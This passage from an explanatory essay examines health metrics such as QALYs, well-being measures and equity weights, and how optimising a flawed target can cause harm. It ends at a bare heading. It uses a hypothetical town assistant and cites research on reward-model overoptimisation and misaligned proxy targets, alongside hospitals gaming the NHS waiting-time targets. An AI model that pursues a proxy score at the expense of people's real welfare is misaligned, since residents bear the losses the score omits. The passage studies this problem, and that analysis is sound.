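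This rule may have survived a legal challenge to the regulations that contain it. Seventeen states sued in September 2024. According to DREDF's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice's Proposed Resolution* (2026), the government and three states proposed a settlement on 31 August that would remove only the provisions on helping disabled people live in their own communities. The Arc's *Texas v. Kennedy (formerly Texas v. Becerra)* lists a final judgment in the case. If the judge adopted the proposal, the 2024 rule on valuing life still stands.

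Axios' *House approves ban on disputed measure for valuing treatments* (2024) reports that the House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 for a wider ban in February 2024, despite opposition from the Biden administration, which saw the ban as a threat to public health work. The bill did not become law. Supporters introduced a new version in June 2025 that would cover all federal health programmes, but Congress Docket's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025) shows no progress since the House sent it to committee.

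If the town were American and its clinics took federal money, the 2024 rule would probably bar them from letting the assistant choose between the two cancer patients by counting QALYs. Buying the software from a contractor wouldn't exempt the clinics, because the rule also covers contractual arrangements.

### Teeth and appendixes

Ranking treatments by formula can place minor care above lifesaving care, as happened in Oregon. In 1989 the state decided to extend Medicaid to more people and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. A commission ranked about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost, divided by the improvement in quality of life and by how long the improvement lasted. On the first list, published in 1990, capping a tooth came just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal, and splints for jaw pain just above removing an inflamed appendix.

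The doctor David Hadorn published some of the figures in 1991. A tooth cap cost about $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08 for four years, or 0.32 QALYs. Removing an appendix cost $5,744 and improved it by 0.97 for 48 years, or about 47 QALYs. For the price of one appendix operation, the state could cap 150 teeth and gain 150 × 0.32 = 48 QALYs. Capping teeth therefore ranks slightly higher, even though a patient with untreated appendicitis would probably die.

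As long as small benefits add up without limit, enough of them will outweigh any life. Some defenders of the method blamed poor data, and Oregon's estimates of costs and benefits were certainly rough, but better data would change only how many teeth would have to be treated to outweigh a life.

Not everyone thinks this is absurd. People drive across town for a slightly better dinner despite a tiny risk of death, so they seem to accept some risk to life for small pleasures. If a million people each take a one-in-a-million risk for that dinner, about one of them will die. The usual reply is that each diner accepts the risk for her own benefit, whereas the patient with appendicitis would die so that other people could have better teeth. Most people find that reply convincing when they can identify the patient. They are less consistent about patients they can't identify, such as those who will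 have a stroke in ten years because the council cut a screening programme.

Oregon's commissioners threw out the first ranking. They sorted treatments into 17 broad categories, put those that saved lives and restored health near the top, and then moved individual items by hand. The federal government rejected the new plan in 1992 because it thought the list relied partly on the public's low opinion of life with a disability. It approved a revised version in 1993. An assistant that acted on the first ranking would have put capping teeth ahead of treating appendicitis. The commissioners could tell that this order was wrong because they had views about fairness that the formula left out.

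Severity weights are meant to put some of those views into the formula. NICE's multipliers depend on how much health people with a condition lose compared with others of the same age. The multiplier is 1.2 if they lose at least 12 QALYs or 85% of their remaining healthy life, and 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or 95%. A patient who would otherwise die of appendicitis would get 1.7, which raises the value of the operation from 47 QALYs to about 79. Outweighing it would then take almost 250 tooth caps instead of about 146, so the bad result is less likely but still possible.

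Severity weights don't settle the dispute over disability either. ISPOR's *Dealing with Disability in Health Technology Assessment (HTA)* (2022) announced a panel on how far British and Dutch weights could satisfy the American ban on discriminatory QALYs. In the example of the two cancer patients, both would die soon without the drug, so both would get the severity weight of 1.7. She would gain 34 weighted QALYs and he would gain 23.8, the same ratio as without the weights.

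Equity weights typically give more weight to health gains for people who can expect less health over their whole lives. A common formula weights a worse-off group's gains by (H/h)^ε relative to a better-off group's, where H is the better-off group's expected lifetime QALYs, h is the worse-off group's, and ε expresses how much inequality matters. If the town's richest fifth can expect 74 QALYs and its poorest fifth 62, an ε of 1 gives the poorest a weight of about 1.2. In a survey published in 2017, Matthew Robson and colleagues asked people in England to choose between programmes that helped rich and poor to different degrees. The typical answer implied an ε of about 11, which makes a healthy year for the poorest fifth count almost seven times as much as one for the richest.

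The weights also depend on how researchers measure health. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (2026) compares measures that count a year with a limiting illness as a complete loss with measures that count it as a partial one. Suppose people in a poor neighbourhood live to 78 with 28 years of illness, and people in a rich one live to 84 with 14. Counting only the years without illness gives 50 healthy years in the poor neighbourhood and 70 in the rich one. Counting each year of illness as 0.7 of a healthy year gives 69.6 and 79.8. With ε set to 5 in both cases, the poor neighbourhood's weight is 5.4 on the first measure and about 2 on the second.

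A council could defend either weight, but residents of the richer neighbourhood would want to know why their healthy years counted for a fifth as much as other people's. NICE allows appeals against its decisions. If the town did the same, somebody would need the authority to overrule the assistant's score, and would have to judge each appeal on some other basis than that score.

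## Health compared with happiness, life satisfaction and people's choices

A council hearing an appeal against the assistant's score could start by asking the resident how her life is going. Researchers have asked millions of people this question, usually by having them rate their overall satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. Some surveys also ask about feelings, such as how happy or worried the person was yesterday. Both kinds of answer measure subjective well-being, and researchers can compare them with the same people's health.

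### Health among other influences

*Explaining Wellbeing* (Layard and De Neve, 2023) compiles estimates, mostly from a large British survey, of how life satisfaction differs between otherwise similar people.

| Difference between people | Difference in life satisfaction (0–10) |
|---|---|
| One more physical illness | −0.22 |
| Ever diagnosed with depression or an anxiety disorder | −0.72 |
| Unemployed rather than employed | −0.70 |
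| A better job (by one standard deviation) | +0.40 |
| Living with a partner rather than single | +0.59 |
| Widowed rather than single | +0.11 |
| Twice the household income | +0.12 |

Suppose the retired bus driver is a widow. In these figures, widowed people rate their lives 0.48 points lower than people with partners, slightly more than the difference associated with two physical illnesses. Her medical record would list the illnesses but might not show that she is widowed. Even together, the factors explain only 19% of the variation in people's ratings.

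These estimates compare different people at one time, so they can't show how much curing an illness would help. When researchers follow the same people over several years, the differences shrink. But the figure for physical illness is probably too low in one respect, because the comparison holds work and mental health constant. A bad back can make a man lose his job and then become depressed, and both are part of the harm it does.

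Clark, Flèche and colleagues (2017), in *The Key Determinants of Happiness and Misery*, analysed five surveys from four countries. In the American data, which covered 268,300 people, the correlation with life satisfaction after allowing for other factors was −0.21 for diagnosed mental illness and −0.05 for physical illness. In Australia the two were almost equal, at −0.18 and −0.17. Cruder measurement may explain part of the American gap, because the American survey only counted physical illnesses while the Australian one used a detailed questionnaire about physical health. In Indonesia both correlations were −0.07, and income mattered more than either.

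Clark and colleagues also estimated how much misery each problem accounts for. About 5.6% of Americans gave answers low enough to count as miserable. Curing all depression and anxiety, with nothing else changing, would reduce that figure by 2.35 percentage points. Bringing the least healthy fifth up to the physical health of everyone else would reduce it by 0.54 points. For Britain, they estimated that lifting one person out of misery would cost about £10,000 a year through treatment for depression and anxiety, and about £100,000 a year through better physical health.

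They describe the costs as very rough. The estimates of misery also assume that mental illness causes the low ratings, but someone whose life is going badly for other reasons is more likely to see a doctor and be diagnosed with depression. Still, an assistant that watched only blood pressure and heart rate would have little information about mental illness, one of the strongest influences on residents' lives.

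### Who judges a person's health

*How strongly related are health status and subjective well-being* pooled 29 studies and found a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4. Health therefore accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in well-being. The correlation depends heavily on who assesses the person's health.

*Associations of Various Health-Ratings with Geriatric Giants, Mortality and Life Satisfaction* compared three health ratings of the same 85-year-olds. Their own ratings explained 17.2% of the variation in their life satisfaction, compared with 7.5% for a nurse's ratings and 4.6% for a doctor's. But the nurse's and doctor's ratings were better at predicting who would die. A council should therefore use a nurse's ratings to find the residents in most danger, but rely on residents' own ratings to find the least satisfied.

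Physical tests predict life satisfaction no better than doctors' assessments do. Among older Finnish women, *Physical capacity, subjective health, and life satisfaction in older women* found that grip strength and balance had no direct link with life satisfaction once the analysis included the women's own views of their health and mobility. Cubi Molla (2013), in *Study of Relationships Between Health and Well being*, found a similar pattern with the standard EQ-5D score, which is used to calculate QALYs. In 183 people with Parkinson's disease, this score explained 19% to 38% of the variation in well-being, depending on the question, while patients' single overall rating of their own health explained 32% to 49%.

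Patients know things a doctor doesn't, such as how tired they are and which activities they have given up. They can also adapt to an illness that still looks serious on a chart. *Health and Wellbeing* (Czap and Briguglio, 2025) reviews a 1993 study in which objective health affected life satisfaction only through how people interpreted their health, which depended partly on their personality.

The remaining reason is that the same person rates both their health and their life satisfaction, and a gloomy person may give low marks to everything. This counts against using self-rated health as a measure of health. Among the 85-year-olds, symptoms of depression affected self-rated health more than any other problem. *Demographic variation in self-rated physical health across 22 countries* cites evidence that self-rated health predicts later illness and death, so it reflects more than mood. But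 some of its strong correlation with life satisfaction arises because the two ratings measure nearly the same thing.

Most of this evidence also comes from single surveys. *Physical health and subjective well-being*, a review of 95 studies of older people, found that self-rated health was the most reliable predictor of well-being. But the results were less consistent in studies that followed people over time, which come closest to showing how an improvement in health would affect well-being.

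### Weights from experience instead of imagination

The values behind QALYs come from people imagining illness. Researchers could instead use the well-being of people who have the illness, as Dolan (2011) did in *Using Happiness to Value Health*. With Robert Metcalfe and others, he used survey data to estimate how much each health problem lowered people's well-being. He then compared the results with the public's time trade-off answers.

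The table shows the comparison for EQ-5D. The trade-off figures are the original British deductions, and the well-being figures come from 1,173 Americans. Dolan rescaled both well-being measures to run from 0 for the lowest possible answer to 1 for the highest. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Problem | Deduction from the public's trade-offs | Loss of life satisfaction | Loss in yesterday's mood |
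|---|---|---|---|
| Some problems walking | 0.069 | 0.016* | 0.002* |
| Moderate pain | 0.123 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| Extreme pain | 0.386 | 0.047* | 0.117* |
| Moderate anxiety or depression | 0.071 | 0.134 | 0.182 |
| Extreme anxiety or depression | 0.236 | 0.280 | 0.388 |

The scales differ, so it is more useful to compare rows. People who imagined the two problems judged moderate anxiety to be about as bad as some trouble walking. Among people who had them, anxiety was associated with a loss of life satisfaction about eight times as large. Dolan attributes the difference to a mistake people also make about paraplegia. They imagine that they would notice their trouble walking all day, but it is anxiety that people keep noticing.

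Some of the figures are unreliable because they rest on few people. Only about 30 people in the sample reported extreme pain, and the three or four who were confined to bed seemed more satisfied than people who could walk freely, surely by chance. The link with anxiety in the last column is also inflated, because the mood score includes how depressed and worried people felt yesterday and so partly repeats the EQ-5D question about anxiety and depression.

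Dolan's British data are stronger, because they cover 19,230 people, many of whom answered twice, five years apart. At first, people with mild physical limitations seemed slightly more satisfied with life than people with none. This difference disappeared once Dolan allowed for age, because older people have more limitations but also tend to be more satisfied. When Dolan compared the same people's answers over time, the effect of poor mental health fell by a third or more, which suggests that personality had explained some of it. Mental health still had the largest effect, with its worst level lowering life satisfaction by 0.145 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.091 for the worst physical functioning and 0.048 for the worst pain.

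Defenders of conventional measures can reply that the fault lies with EQ-5D, which has only one question about mental health. *Subjective wellbeing versus utility* found that EQ-5D was among the worst health questionnaires at explaining well-being, while a broader one, AQoL-8D, explained it fully. This criticism of EQ-5D is fair, but AQoL-8D includes questions about happiness, relationships and self-worth, so its success mostly shows that a health measure predicts well-being when it contains questions about well-being.

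### Getting used to illness

Czap and Briguglio describe a 2023 study that adds to the evidence that people partly adapt to disability. After people became disabled, their life satisfaction and their view of their own health both fell sharply and then partly recovered, and life satisfaction recovered more. Individuals differed a great deal. People with chronic pain seem to adapt more slowly or not at all, though the evidence is older and more limited.

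Dolan argues that people do not adapt to depression. This is true almost by definition, because someone who no longer felt low would no longer be depressed, but it still matters in practice. A year of untreated depression is likely to be bad throughout, while the tenth year of using a wheelchair may be much better than the first. Giving every year in a health state the same value can therefore misdirect treatment.

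A health programme can also improve people's lives without changing their biomarkers. In 2008 Oregon had too few Medicaid places for everyone who wanted one, so it held a lottery, which allowed researchers to compare winners with losers. After about a year, the people who gained insurance reported better health and greater happiness. After two years, the gain in happiness had disappeared, and blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar had not improved significantly, but the rate of depression had fallen by about 30%. An assistant judging the programme by its effect on biomarkers would have recommended closing it.

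### Healthy countries and flourishing countries

*The Global Flourishing Study* surveys more than 200,000 people in 22 countries every year for five years. It covers the same six domains as the scheme Ruan and colleagues use, from happiness to financial security, and combines the answers into an index. *The things that money can't buy* (Laine Perfas, 2026) reports that in the latest results, Indonesia, the Philippines, Israel, Mexico and Poland had the highest scores, and Japan and Turkey the lowest. Yet life expectancy in Japan is about 84 years, more than ten years longer than in Indonesia.

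Life expectancy would be a poor guide to which of these countries' residents think their lives are going well. This doesn't mean that good health makes people unhappy. Israelis also live long lives, and the index itself includes people's ratings of their own health. People in Japan may also be more reluctant to give anything a high rating.

The ranking also depends on the question asked. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who co-leads the study and identified the three causes of the surrogate paradox, told Laine Perfas in an interview that people in richer countries tend to rate their lives more highly overall but report less meaning and worse relationships. Many international comparisons use Cantril's ladder, which asks people to place their lives between the worst and the best possible for them. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder* found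 that answers to a plain question about satisfaction correlate more strongly with the other parts of flourishing than ladder ratings do.

Age groups differ in a similar way. Young adults are the healthiest by almost any clinical measure, but in the study's first results, published in 2025, average flourishing was roughly flat from 18 to 49 and then rose with age. If the town's assistant used medical records to decide whom to help first, it would put most of the unhappy young people last.

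In Layard and De Neve's comparison of countries, health is moderately related to how people rate their lives. Ten more years of healthy life are associated with a score 0.3 points higher on Cantril's ladder. The difference is about the same when the share of people who have somebody to count on in trouble is 15 percentage points higher. Countries differ in too many other ways for this to prove that either one causes the higher score.

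### When people choose something else

People's choices are another check on what they value, and people don't always choose what they expect to make them happiest. In a 2012 paper, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones gave about 2,700 Americans pairs of hypothetical options and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and six hours of sleep.

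The option people said they would choose matched the one they predicted would make them happier more than four times out of five. When the two differed, other factors helped to explain the choice, including a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status. Mistaken predictions about happiness don't explain these differences, because the researchers compared people's choices with their own predictions.

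The choices were imaginary, but the same team found a similar pattern in a real choice when it surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students' rankings implied trade-offs between features such as prestige and social life that differed from those implied by their predictions of their own happiness. A hedonist could say that the students were making a mistake, while a desire theorist would say that happiness was only one of the things they wanted.

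Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot later estimated how much weight people give to different aspects of life. They asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between hypothetical changes in pairs of aspects from a list of 136. Health ranked near the top, along with the well-being of one's family, security, freedom and being a good person. This supports giving health a large weight in any measure of welfare, but it also shows that a measure of health alone would leave out much of what people value.

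Many people knowingly give up some health for these other things:

- **Parenthood.** A German study published in 2019 found that new mothers slept about an hour less a night in the first three months after their first child's birth, and that parents' sleep had not fully recovered six years later. Dolan reports that having children has no effect on life satisfaction on average, so neither a sleep tracker nor a satisfaction survey would explain why people want them. Many parents say that children give their lives meaning.
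- **Dangerous sport.** Between 1921 and 2006, about 1.3% of the climbers who went above base camp on Everest died. Climbers know the mountain is dangerous, and many of them go back.
- **Care for others.** Someone who donates a kidney runs a risk of about 3 in 10,000 of dying from the operation. One American study put donors' lifetime risk of kidney failure at 90 in 10,000, compared with 14 in 10,000 for equally healthy people who keep both kidneys.

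An assistant that maximised each resident's own health would advise against donating a kidney. One that maximised the town's total QALYs would favour donation, and might pressure people who had good reasons to refuse. Both would consider the donor's own wishes only as far as they helped or hindered that goal.

People's choices can also be a poor guide to their welfare. Some of the climbers may have underestimated the danger, and some people care for a relative because nobody else will. But if the bus driver skips a check-up to look after her grandson, the missed appointment is only weak evidence that her life is going badly.

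### WELLBYs and well-being QALYs

Economists have designed units that measure well-being as QALYs measure health. One of these, the WELLBY, is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, for one person for one year. If a council's visiting service raises the ratings of 200 lonely residents by half a point for a year, it produces 200 × 0.5 = 100 WELLBYs. The British Treasury's 2021 guidance values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, so the council could justify spending up to £1.3 million on the service. Economists can also use WELLBYs to compare a bus route with a clinic, which they can't do well with QALYs.

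The Treasury's lower value for a WELLBY, £10,000, depends heavily on assumptions. The Treasury valued a QALY, which is a year in full health, at about £70,000. It then assumed that people in full health rate their lives at 8 and that a life rated 1 is no better than being dead. A year in full health is therefore worth 8 − 1 = 7 WELLBYs, and £70,000 divided by 7 is £10,000.

In a series of essays for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Derek Foster cites a much lower estimate, which implies that moving from the bottom to the top of the QALY scale raises life satisfaction by only about 2.3 points. A treatment that improves someone's health from 0.7 to 0.8 for a year would then produce 0.23 WELLBYs instead of 0.7. If the lower estimate is right, a council's switch from QALYs to WELLBYs would make many physical treatments look much less valuable relative to a visiting service.

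Foster proposes a compromise called the subjective wellbeing-based health-adjusted life-year, or sHALY. It keeps the descriptions of health states used for QALYs or DALYs, but values each state by its effect on the well-being of people who are in it. This would shift money towards mental health. It would also correct some serious errors in existing valuations. Foster cites evidence that many people in states that EQ-5D scores as worse than death say they are reasonably happy.

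Someone still has to decide which rating is equivalent to being dead. Foster tentatively suggests 2 out of 10. If people in some health state rate their lives at 6 on average, the state is then worth (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. If 0 were equivalent to being dead instead, the state would be worth 0.6, and extending these people's lives would count for a fifth more. Dolan would treat the lowest possible rating as equivalent to death, partly because so few people give it, but then no life could be rated worse than death.

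Another problem is that people in the worst conditions, such as severe dementia or extreme pain, rarely answer surveys. Foster would fill these gaps with evidence from relatives and other sources. He also thinks health agencies might insist on giving some value to curing mild disabilities that don't affect well-being. A sHALY would therefore still include judgements about what matters besides people's ratings.

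Cookson, Cotton-Barrett and colleagues, in *Years of Good Life Based on Consumption and Health*, take a different approach and don't ask people to rate their lives at all. They estimate the quality of each year from a person's health and from consumption, which roughly means their material standard of living, and then add up the years:

lifetime well-being = Σₜ w(cₜ, hₜ)

Here cₜ is consumption in year t, hₜ is health on the QALY scale, and the function w converts the two into quality of life. A year in full health with a good standard of living scores 1, and a richer person can score more than 1.

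They mainly criticise valuing benefits by what people would pay. They imagine a dying billionaire who would pay a billion dollars for three more months of chemotherapy, and a poor young man who can't pay one dollar to get rid of a painful skin disease for fifty years. Adding up what each would pay favours the billionaire, but the young man's gain is far larger when measured by the well-being QALY.

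Cookson and colleagues argue that their data are easier to get and more informative than satisfaction ratings. The assistant also couldn't raise the score by flattering residents. But the simple version of the formula assumes that two people with the same health value get the same benefit from money. Cookson and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false. Someone with severe depression may enjoy extra money less than someone with equally severe arthritis. The formula also leaves out the bus driver's relationship with the grandson, unless the council adds a separate term for relationships and decides how much weight to give it.

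### How far to trust the ratings

People's ratings of their lives can correct health measures only if the ratings are sound. The most familiar worry is that mood affects them, but a famous finding behind this worry has not held up well. In a 1983 experiment, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found that people telephoned on sunny days rated their lives more highly than people telephoned on rainy ones. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless looked at answers from more than a million Americans and found almost no effect of the weather.

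The order of the questions can matter more. The economist Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives considerably lower if the interviewer had just asked them about politics, an effect at least as large as that of the 2008 financial crisis. A council can avoid this problem by keeping its questionnaire the same every year, but its results may not be comparable with those of a town that uses a different one.

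People also use the scale differently. Dolan cites German research showing that people who answer the same survey every year drift away from the ends of the scale, so a slow fall in reported satisfaction among the most satisfied may only reflect a change in how they answer. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and colleagues have tried to correct for differences in scale use by asking questions that have the same right answer for everyone, much like asking everyone to rate the same fictional person. The correction changed some standard findings but not others.

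Adaptation affects QALYs as well as measures of happiness, because QALYs rely on people's answers to health questionnaires. Dolan describes a person with mild arthritis who reports "some problems walking about", then loses both legs, learns to walk on artificial ones and gives the same answer.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more fundamental objection in 2019. A rating of 8 is higher than a rating of 7, but the step from 7 to 8 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4, and averages depend on the size of the steps. Suppose well-being is normally distributed in two neighbourhoods, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first, and an average of 5.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the second. The first seems better off.

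Suppose instead that the steps get larger towards the top, so that someone at level h has a well-being of eʰ. For a normal curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the average of eʰ is e^(μ + σ²/2). This is about 665 (e^6.5) for the first neighbourhood and about 1,020 (e^6.925) for the second. The order has reversed, although every resident would give the same answer as before. Bond and Lang showed that such changes of scale could reverse nine well-known findings from happiness research, including those about disability and marriage.

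The objection is logically correct, so researchers have responded by asking how uneven the scale would have to be to reverse a result. In this example, the step from 9 to 10 would have to be at least 13 times as large as the step from 1 to 2. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued that many of the reversals would require people to use the scale in ways that there is no reason to expect. Andrew Oswald asked people to rate their own height and found that the ratings rose roughly in line with their measured height. This suggests that people tend to space their answers evenly, although they may not rate happiness the way they rate height.

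The best evidence on whether the steps of a satisfaction scale are equal comes from what people do after giving their ratings. In 2022 Kaiser and Oswald analysed data on about 700,000 people in three countries. The lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it, and the relationship was close to a straight line. If the steps were very unequal, we would expect the line to bend sharply.

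These replies justify using averages when the difference is large or when the two groups' answers are similarly spread out. Foster cautions that people seem willing to give up more years of life for a gain near the bottom of the scale than for an equal gain near the top. The council could also compare medians. The median is 6 in the first neighbourhood and 5.8 in the second, so the first would rank higher however the scale was stretched. But the median would stay the same if the most miserable residents became more miserable, and the council would most want to hear about them.

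## What happens when a health measure is optimised hard

A council can use average blood pressure or average satisfaction to spot a bad year without knowing exactly how the figure relates to people's lives, because the relation only has to hold for the town as it is. In most towns, healthier residents also tend to have more money, more friends and safer homes, partly because nobody has tried to improve one of these things at the expense of the others. An assistant that maximises measured health will look for the arrangements that raise it most, which may be unlike any town in the data. In some of these the readings will be wrong, and in others they will be right but residents will have given up too much else.

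### Ten units of health and companionship

Even a perfectly accurate measure can do harm as a target. Suppose the retired bus driver has ten units of time and effort to divide between her health, h, and the company of other people, c. Her welfare is ln h + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling either one always adds the same amount to her welfare, and an extra unit of either adds less the more of it she already has. The assistant's target is only the health part, ln h.

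| Health | Companionship | Target | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |

The first move helps her, because she had too little health and plenty of company. Beyond the even split, each extra unit of health adds less to her welfare than she loses from having less company. The last move raises the target by less than 0.1 but lowers her welfare by 2.2. A councillor who saw only the target would see progress throughout, slowing a little towards the end.

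Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They assume that people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but that the attributes compete for limited resources. The machine's target covers only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps going until it can't raise the target any further. If it reaches a final state, every attribute missing from the target has fallen to its lowest possible level. For example, if the target included health but not companionship, any companionship above the minimum could still be traded for more health, so the machine wouldn't have finished.

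The lowest possible level might be tolerable, so this isn't yet a disaster. A further theorem gives the conditions under which welfare eventually falls below any given level. Some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and any very large change to the world must be either impossible or bad on balance. Steadily diminishing returns, as in the bus driver's case, are nearly enough to guarantee the second condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content and affects advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, content diversity and community well-being. They tried every pair of these as the target, and each pair eventually left people worse off than at the start.

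The assumption about competing resources is the easiest to dispute. Lonely people tend to have worse health, so an assistant pursuing health has some reason to protect their friendships. Suppose the health score is ln m + ¼ ln c, where m is medical care and c is company. The bus driver also values company for its own sake, so her welfare is the health score plus another ln c. With ten units to divide, the score is highest at 8 units of care and 2 of company, while her welfare is highest at about 4.4 and 5.6. If she starts with 2 units of care and 8 of company, maximising the score lowers her welfare from 3.29 to 2.95. The loss is limited because company also raises the health score, so the assistant leaves her some.

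The size of the loss also depends on what the AI system controls. An assistant that only sends messages has little power to separate people from their friends, but one that runs the buses, allocates housing and sets visiting hours has much more. Some improvements involve almost no loss, such as reminding people to take tablets they already want to take. The theorem describes where optimisation ends up, so it does not rule out years of real gains beforehand.

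Adding the missing attribute to the target doesn't necessarily solve the problem if health still earns credit of its own. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either stay in a state that is useful only as a means or move on to what is valuable in itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the valuable thing earns 100 points, after which the agent spends about 1,000 days earning nothing. If the target wrongly gives 5 points for each day in the useful state, staying earns 5 points a day, while moving on averages about 0.1. The agent therefore stays for ever and never gets anything of value. Similarly, an assistant that credited the bus driver with a few points for every well-rested day might advise her never to make the tiring journey to see her sister, even though that journey is one of her reasons for staying healthy.

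### When a flawed target still helps

Real targets contain errors as well as omissions, and some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a measure that is too high by a constant amount. A cuff that adds 5 points to everyone's blood pressure still ranks treatments correctly. The paper also cites research in which optimising an imperfect measure harder can make the true value rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

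The outcome depends heavily on how large the errors in the measure can get. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat a measure as the goal plus an error, and ask how high the goal is when the measure is extremely high. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1 respectively, the goal averages roughly 80% of the measure among the top cases, however high the measure gets. Optimising the measure harder therefore keeps improving the goal, even though the measure becomes useless for ranking the top cases against each other.

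If enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, the very highest readings will be mostly error. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors also tend to occur when the goal is low. Raising the minimum reading required then drives the goal towards zero, and with one choice of settings, doubling that minimum cuts the average value of the goal to a quarter. This is the strong, harmful form of Goodhart's law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang described.

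Blood pressure readings taken by a nurse with a cuff mostly have small errors, but a swapped blood sample, a tracker worn by a dog or an edited record can make a measurement wrong by any amount. An assistant that can only recommend exercise will therefore probably encounter mostly small errors, while one that can also influence how people take and store readings may encounter much larger ones. Whether a measure is safe to optimise can therefore depend on what the assistant is able to influence.

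In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues observed a turning point in experiments with language models. They trained models to score highly with an automatic judge, and used a separate, better judge to represent what people really wanted. The better judge's scores rose at first and then fell as training moved the models further from their starting behaviour. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much collecting more data on people's preferences would delay the decline. They found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons between answers. By that rule, a designer who starts with 100 comparisons needs about 100 million to double the gain.

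Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) expect much worse from very capable systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* studies machines that pursue a fixed target defined by outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a capable enough machine does worse than one that acts at random. A robot with random controls just falls over, whereas a brilliant one with a slightly wrong goal can change the world on a large scale. The researchers calculate that a safe target would need an impractical amount of information about what people want. But they also prove that a machine with the right, limited amount of capability produces valuable results, which fits the move from (2, 8) to (5, 5).

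Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to do harm, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. They conclude that developers should limit optimisation on principle, and that the harmful form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The conclusion about defaults seems too strong, since it rests on how many ways a target can go wrong and not on evidence about how large the errors usually are. Their argument about prediction is harder to dispute. The council could find out that it had passed the even split only afterwards, by asking residents about their lives.

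### English waiting times

Governments have already had managers and doctors optimise health measures on a large scale. From 2001, England's health department published a rating of up to three stars for each health service organisation, and managers of those that did badly could lose their jobs. The tricks that hospitals used to meet the four-hour emergency target, such as keeping patients outside in ambulances, have become a standard illustration of Goodhart's law, but the targets also did a lot of good.

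Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report that the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are a useful comparison because they had no star ratings. In March 2003, according to official figures, almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In the other three countries, between 10% and 22% of people on the list had waited that long.

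Some of the reported improvement was not real. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of services had "corrected" their response times. Some services' records showed many responses just under eight minutes and almost none just over. Auditors also found that nine hospital organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. Patients' own accounts are a partial check on the official figures. In 2004–05, 77% of patients said they had got through the emergency department within four hours, while the official figure was 96%. But the patients' figure had risen by eight percentage points in two years, so times probably did improve.

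The worst harm that Bevan and Hood describe came from neglect. One hospital met its target for new eye patients without having to falsify anything. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. This case is close to the theorem's assumptions, since new and returning patients needed the same doctors and clinic hours.

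Later research on deaths suggests the emergency target was better than its reputation. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the spike in patients leaving just before the four-hour mark to estimate how long they would have waited without a deadline. The target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes and cut their deaths by 14% within 30 days and 3% within one year. The estimate assumes that staff did not choose healthier patients to hurry through, and Gruber and colleagues found few differences between the hurried patients and others.

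*The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research institute, reports that the target prevented about 15,000 deaths in 2012–13 and raised admissions by 12%. Many of the extra patients had minor problems and received little treatment on the wards, so staff had probably gamed the target by admitting them before the four hours ran out. Meeting the target still saved lives. Deaths fell most for conditions in which speed matters, such as sepsis and stroke, and not for cancers.

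The target worked because waiting is itself dangerous. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a study of more than five million English patients, which linked one extra death to every 82 admissions delayed by six to eight hours. Cutting the wait removes a cause of harm, unlike raising someone's heart rate variability. The target has since become much weaker. Hospitals dealt with 98% of patients in time when it was new, but the health service's plan for 2025–26 set a goal of only 78%.

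### Payments for blood pressure and penalties for readmission

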